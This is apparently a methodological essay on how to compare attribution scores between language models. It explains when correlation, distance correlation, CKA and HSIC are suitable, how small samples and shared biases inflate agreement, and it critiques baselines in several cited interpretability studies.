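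Both tables also have to measure the same kind of influence. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) applies one attribution method to one model, prompt and generated text, and gets different results when measuring what influenced the next token than when measuring how the prompt influenced the response. Using the same method on both models is necessary but may not be enough. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), attribution methods agreed only weakly with one another on DistilBERT, but some of them agreed strongly on a BiLSTM. Part of the difference between two models' attributions may therefore come from how the method behaves on each architecture.

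### When the columns match

| Columns | Do they match between models? | Suitable score |
|---|---|---|
| Words in a shared template | Yes | Correlation between matching columns |
| Training examples that both models saw | Yes | Correlation between matching columns |
| Attention heads | Usually only between versions of one model | Corrected dCor² or debiased CKA |
| Learned features | Rarely | Corrected dCor² or debiased CKA |

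If the two tables have matching columns, ordinary correlation is better because dCor ignores which column is which. Suppose the first model relies entirely on the subject of the sentence in half the prompts and entirely on the verb in the others, and the second model does the opposite. With one column for the subject and one for the verb, a prompt whose row is (1, 0) in the first table has the row (0, 1) in the second, and vice versa. The distance between any two prompts is the same in both tables, so dCor is 1, even though the models never rely on the same word and the correlation between matching columns is −1.

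Attribution vectors with matching columns can be compared directly. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) uses the cosine distance between vectors from different training runs. A researcher can also correlate each column across prompts, or each prompt's scores across columns, and these two correlations can disagree. In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) found that many attribution methods correlated highly column by column but often ranked the features differently for individual cases.

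Much of the disagreement between attributions has been traced to the reference value, the input against which a method measures each feature's effect. In a linear model, a feature's attribution is its coefficient times the difference between its value and the reference. Suppose two features have coefficients of 1 and values of 1 and 2. With a reference of 0 for both, their attributions are 1 and 2. If the references are instead the features' averages, say 0 and 2, the attributions are 1 and 0, and the ranking reverses. Changing a feature's reference shifts its attributions by the same amount for every sample, so it affects neither their correlation with another column nor the distance correlation. In a nonlinear network the shift can vary between samples, so it is safer to use the same reference for both models.

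Attributions to training examples can also be compared by testing whether one model's attributions predict the other's behaviour. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) estimated how much each ImageNet training image affected small image classifiers, then used these estimates to predict how a large classifier's losses would change when it was trained on different subsets of the images. The rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.21 when the attributions came from the large model itself and 0.19 when they came from models 1,000 times smaller. The small models' attributions therefore achieved about 90% of the large model's own score, although both scores seem low in isolation.

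### Twenty-five prompts

Suppose a researcher attributes the answers of GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B to their heads on 25 prompts. The tables have 3,600 and 25,600 cells, but the sample size is 25. If all the heads varied independently and equally, the baseline formula for linear CKA would give

√[ 144/(25 + 144) × 1,024/(25 + 1,024) ] ≈ 0.91

and plug-in dCor would be about 0.99 for unrelated tables. Real attributions probably vary in fewer directions. With an effective dimension of 5 in each table, the CKA baseline would be only 0.17. A plug-in CKA of 0.6 could therefore be well below chance or far above it, and shuffling the prompts in one of the tables would show which.

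The bias-corrected estimate of dCor² averages 0 over the shuffles, with a standard deviation of √(2/(25 × 22)), or about 0.06. The estimate must exceed about 0.10 to be significant at the 5% level. By the rule of thumb for normal data, a test with 25 prompts has a power of 0.8 only if the population dCor² is at least 0.14. Detecting a value of 0.05 with the same power would take about 70 prompts. Adding heads would not increase power the way adding prompts does.

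The number of cells also overstates the sample size when the columns match. Suppose both models have the same 144 heads, and the researcher correlates all 3,600 pairs of cells. If the cells were independent, the correlation between unrelated tables would have a standard deviation of 0.017. But if each model uses its heads in nearly the same way on every prompt, the cells amount to little more than 144 separate comparisons, and the standard deviation is about 0.08. A researcher who assumed independence would then consider a correlation of 0.1 highly significant, even though chance could easily produce it.

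Tokens from the same prompt aren't independent observations. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) compares two heads by taking the cosine between their attention matrices on each prompt, then averaging over prompts. In a model whose tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, a 100-token prompt gives 5,050 attention weights per head but only one cosine per pair of heads. If a researcher gives each token its own row instead, the permutation test has to shuffle whole prompts, keeping each prompt's rows together.

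### Scale and sign

Many attribution methods divide up the difference between the model's output on a prompt and its output on the reference, so attributions tend to be large on prompts where that difference is large. If the difference is large on the same prompts for both models, their attribution tables can agree even when the models use their heads in unrelated ways.

In the extreme case, each model has one fixed pattern over its heads, and the prompt only scales that pattern by a factor shared by both models. Distances between prompts are then proportional in the two tables, so dCor is 1 whatever the patterns are. A permutation test will rightly detect this dependence, but it concerns the strength of the response, not which heads produce it.

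Dividing each row by the sum of its absolute values removes this shared scale. In the example, all the rows within each table become identical, which leaves nothing to compare. Dividing by the ordinary sum is risky because positive and negative attributions can nearly cancel. Attributions of 5 and −4.9 add up to 0.1, so they would become 50 and −49, making that prompt an extreme outlier. Using absolute values avoids this problem but still gives prompts with tiny attributions as much weight as the rest, although their patterns may be mostly noise.

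Distance correlation also ignores the sign of a whole column. If a head supports the correct answer in one model and the matching head opposes it equally strongly in the other, the reversal is a reflection, which leaves all distances unchanged even when the attributions keep their signs. Where heads match, ordinary correlation would show the opposition as a negative value.

### Sparse and heavy-tailed attributions

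Often, most attributions are close to zero, which makes simple counts of agreement misleading. If two models each have non-zero scores in a random 5% of cells, they will agree on whether a cell is zero about 90% of the time.

Sparse learned features cause a different problem for CKA. Suppose each feature is active on a random 1% of prompts. In a sample of 25 prompts, about 88% of the features that are active at all will be active on only one prompt. Such a feature adds nothing to the dot product between two different prompts. It only adds to the prompt's dot product with itself, which debiased linear CKA leaves out. In the plug-in version, many such features push both kernel matrices towards the identity and the score towards 1.

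A few large attributions can also dominate the estimate. With 25 rows, one outlier about 8 standard deviations out in both models is enough to raise squared dCor between two unrelated columns to 0.5, and heavy-tailed attributions could easily include one that large. The corrected estimate resists a single outlier but not two similar ones, so recomputing it without each prompt, and without each group of similar prompts, matters more than in large samples.

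Cosine similarity can also be high when two representations share little structure. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026) cites earlier work in which a few high-variance coordinates dominated the cosine between representations. The paper's own experiments compare a head's output at a token with that token's value vector, which the head would copy if it attended only to that token. A null model based on earlier tokens accounted for 48% to 63% of the cosine.

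### Shared preferences for positions and words

Attributions can favour certain positions even when position is irrelevant. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained BERT and ModernBERT classifiers on random sequences of 20 tokens with random labels, so there was nothing to learn. They recorded which token each of six attribution methods scored highest. The preferences were systematic and differed between models and methods. On one data set, for example, the plain gradient method strongly favoured the start of the sequence in ModernBERT, while integrated gradients favoured full stops over commas.

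Two models that favour the same token positions would agree about which tokens are important even if they had learned nothing in common. If every prompt has the same length and template, double centring removes a preference that is constant across prompts. When lengths vary, the preferred positions fall on different parts of each prompt in both models, so the shared preference can remain after centring and make the models appear to agree.

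### A baseline for a correlation of 0.93

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *From Five Dimensions to Many*, gave language models a person's answers to 20 personality questions and asked them to predict that person's answers to nine other questionnaires. Other models then read the reasoning and listed which of the 20 answers each prediction had relied on. The resulting 20-entry attribution vectors had an average Pearson correlation of 0.934 between models. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the models independently arrive at the same strategy.

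The correlation can't support that conclusion without a baseline correlation between vectors that ought to differ. If some personality questions are useful for almost every prediction, two models will have similar vectors whatever they are predicting. A suitable check would compare one model's vector for a question about stress with another model's vector for a question on a different topic, such as attitudes to the future. If those mismatched vectors also had a correlation of 0.9, the matched value of 0.93 would mostly reflect a general reliance on certain personality questions.

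Averaging can also raise the correlation. Suppose two models share one fixed pattern, and half the variance in each vector is independent noise. Single vectors from the two models would have a correlation of 0.5, but averages of 14 vectors would have a correlation of 0.93. The higher correlation measures how similar the average patterns are, and is little evidence of whether the models rely on the same answers for a particular person.

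The attributions also come from written reasoning, which may not reflect what caused the prediction, and the models that annotate it may interpret it in similar ways. According to the appendix, the average excludes only the diagonal of a matrix of reasoning and annotating models, so it seems to include cases where two annotators read the same model's reasoning.

Other results in the study show how much the baseline matters. When Liu and colleagues grouped the 20 questions into five personality factors, the models' attributions had a correlation of 0.981 with the weights of a regression trained on human answers. But attributions from a simple measure of similarity in wording already had a correlation of 0.787. For the 20 separate questions, the models' correlation with the human weights was only 0.207, so models can agree closely with one another about individual questions while agreeing little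 with the human data.

Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, provide the kind of baseline missing here. For 67 language models and 850 documents, they measured how much attention each token received, averaged over heads and later positions and weighted by how much each head wrote from that token. To compare models that tokenize text differently, they spread the scores over characters. They then removed the average effect of position and calculated rank correlations.

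| Comparison | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|
| One model with the average of the other 66, same document | 0.867 |
| One model with the average of the other 66, different document | 0.015 |
| Two models, same document | 0.761 |
| One training run of Pythia-410M with the average of nine others | 0.942 |

The comparison with a different document gives a baseline close to zero, and the repeated training runs give a realistic upper limit. Given this range, 0.867 is good evidence that models attend to the same parts of a document. The table also shows that a model agrees more closely with an average of 66 models than with a single one.

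Attention is only a rough guide to influence, so Maiorca and colleagues also used gradients to measure how strongly the predicted probability of the next token depended on each input token. Across 16 models, each model's gradient scores correlated at 0.772 with the average of the other models on the same document, and at 0.034 on a different one. Leaving models from the same family out of the average lowered the same-document correlation to 0.677. Models can agree without understanding the text in the same way. Their attention scores still correlated at 0.611 on repeated sentences, random DNA letters and random symbols, which suggests that simple features of the input account for part of the agreement.

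Attention heads were harder to compare because a head in one model has no direct counterpart in another. Maiorca and colleagues averaged each head's share of attention over documents and grouped the heads into ten bins by depth. The rank correlation between models with different architectures averaged 0.37 over 2,031 pairs, compared with 0.00 after shuffling the heads. This average is informative, but 0.37 would mean little for a single pair, because with ten bins the rank correlation between unrelated models has a standard deviation of 1/3.

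Distance correlation could compare the heads without bins, using documents as rows, but it would measure only how the two models' patterns vary together across documents. Within one model, the pattern over heads on a single document had a correlation of 0.953 with the average over the other documents, so it changed little from one document to the next. Double centring removes whatever is the same for every document, so the score would depend only on those small changes. It could be near zero even for two models with similar average patterns.

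### Twelve attribution methods in seven models

The closest use of CKA is in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026). It compares 12 ways of estimating how much each training document influenced an output. The methods draw on gradients, internal activations, embeddings from separate models, and overlap in wording. Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned seven base models on each of five tasks and used 1,000 random documents for each of the 35 combinations.

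Each method represents a document as a vector, and most score the document's influence on a test example by taking the dot product of their vectors. CKA compares the document vectors of two methods, while Spearman's rank correlation compares their final scores. Schoenegger and Roth used each measure to group similar methods into a tree, then correlated the trees.

The trees from CKA and from Spearman's correlation had an average correlation of only 0.05. Trees from different tasks and models had an average correlation of 0.73 when both used CKA and 0.61 when both used Spearman's correlation, so instability can't explain the low agreement between the two measures. How interchangeable two methods seem depends heavily on whether one compares the vectors or the scores.

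For a given task, the methods formed similar groupings across the seven models, with average correlations of 0.84 to 0.97 for CKA and 0.74 to 0.95 for Spearman's. The methods therefore relate to one another in much the same way in each model, but the documents they identify may still differ between models. For example, two gradient methods could agree perfectly within a Qwen model and within a Llama model even if the two models depended on entirely different documents.

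Small-sample bias may also affect the CKA groupings. The printed formula includes each document's comparison with itself and shows no centring step. Even with centring, two unrelated sets of vectors for 1,000 documents would have a baseline CKA of 0.33 if their effective dimension were 500, but only 0.05 if it were 50. Gradient vectors have many entries, so some of the similarity among gradient methods could be due to chance. The stability of the groupings across models does not rule this out, because the same bias would occur in every model.

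Sign may explain another of Schoenegger and Roth's findings. For each test example, they used only the difference between one method's scores for two documents to predict which document another method would score higher. These predictions were accurate between gradient similarity and influence functions (which also use the curvature of the loss), but the rank correlation was negligible. They suggest that methods can agree on the relative importance of documents without agreeing on the full ranking.

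However, the prediction rule can give the difference a negative weight, so it works equally well when one method reverses the other's order. An accuracy of 0.75 on a test example corresponds to a Kendall rank correlation of about 0.5 or −0.5. High accuracy with an average correlation near zero therefore suggests that the two methods agree on some test examples and give opposite rankings on others. The distribution of the correlations over test examples would show whether they do.

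### HSIC as an attribution method

HSIC can also produce the attributions themselves. Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022), in *Making Sense of Dependence*, used it to find which parts of an image affect a classifier's output:

1. Divide the image into a 7 × 7 grid of 49 patches.
2. Make many copies of the image, and in each copy black out every patch with probability 1/2.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record its output.
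4. For each patch, compute HSIC between the patch's state (visible or black) and the output. A higher value means that the patch matters more.

A later paper, *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods* (2025), instead starts with the HSIC between the output and all the input features together. It then divides this value among the features using Shapley values, a game-theory rule for sharing out a joint result.

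In Novello and colleagues' method, each row is a masked copy of the same image, so the sample size is the number of copies, which is 764 in the fast version and 1,536 in the more accurate one. For 100 images, they compared the ranking of patches from smaller samples with the ranking from 13,000 copies. HSIC approached its large-sample ranking faster than two earlier masking methods approached theirs. This shows that the estimates settle quickly, but it doesn't test whether they identify the right patches.

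The scores come from the plug-in estimator, which is biased upward, so even irrelevant patches have positive scores. This bias should hardly change the ranking, because it is about the same for every patch: all the patches have the same chance of being black and share the same outputs. Random error matters more. With 764 copies, the states of two patches typically have a chance correlation of about 0.04, and an irrelevant patch will score too high if its state happens to correlate with that of an important patch.

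This error could create false agreement between models. If both models receive the same masked copies and rely on the same important patch, the same irrelevant patches will score too high in both. Drawing separate random masks for each model avoids the problem. Repeating the procedure on one model with new masks also shows how closely its attributions agree from run to run, which gives a ceiling for judging its agreement with another model.
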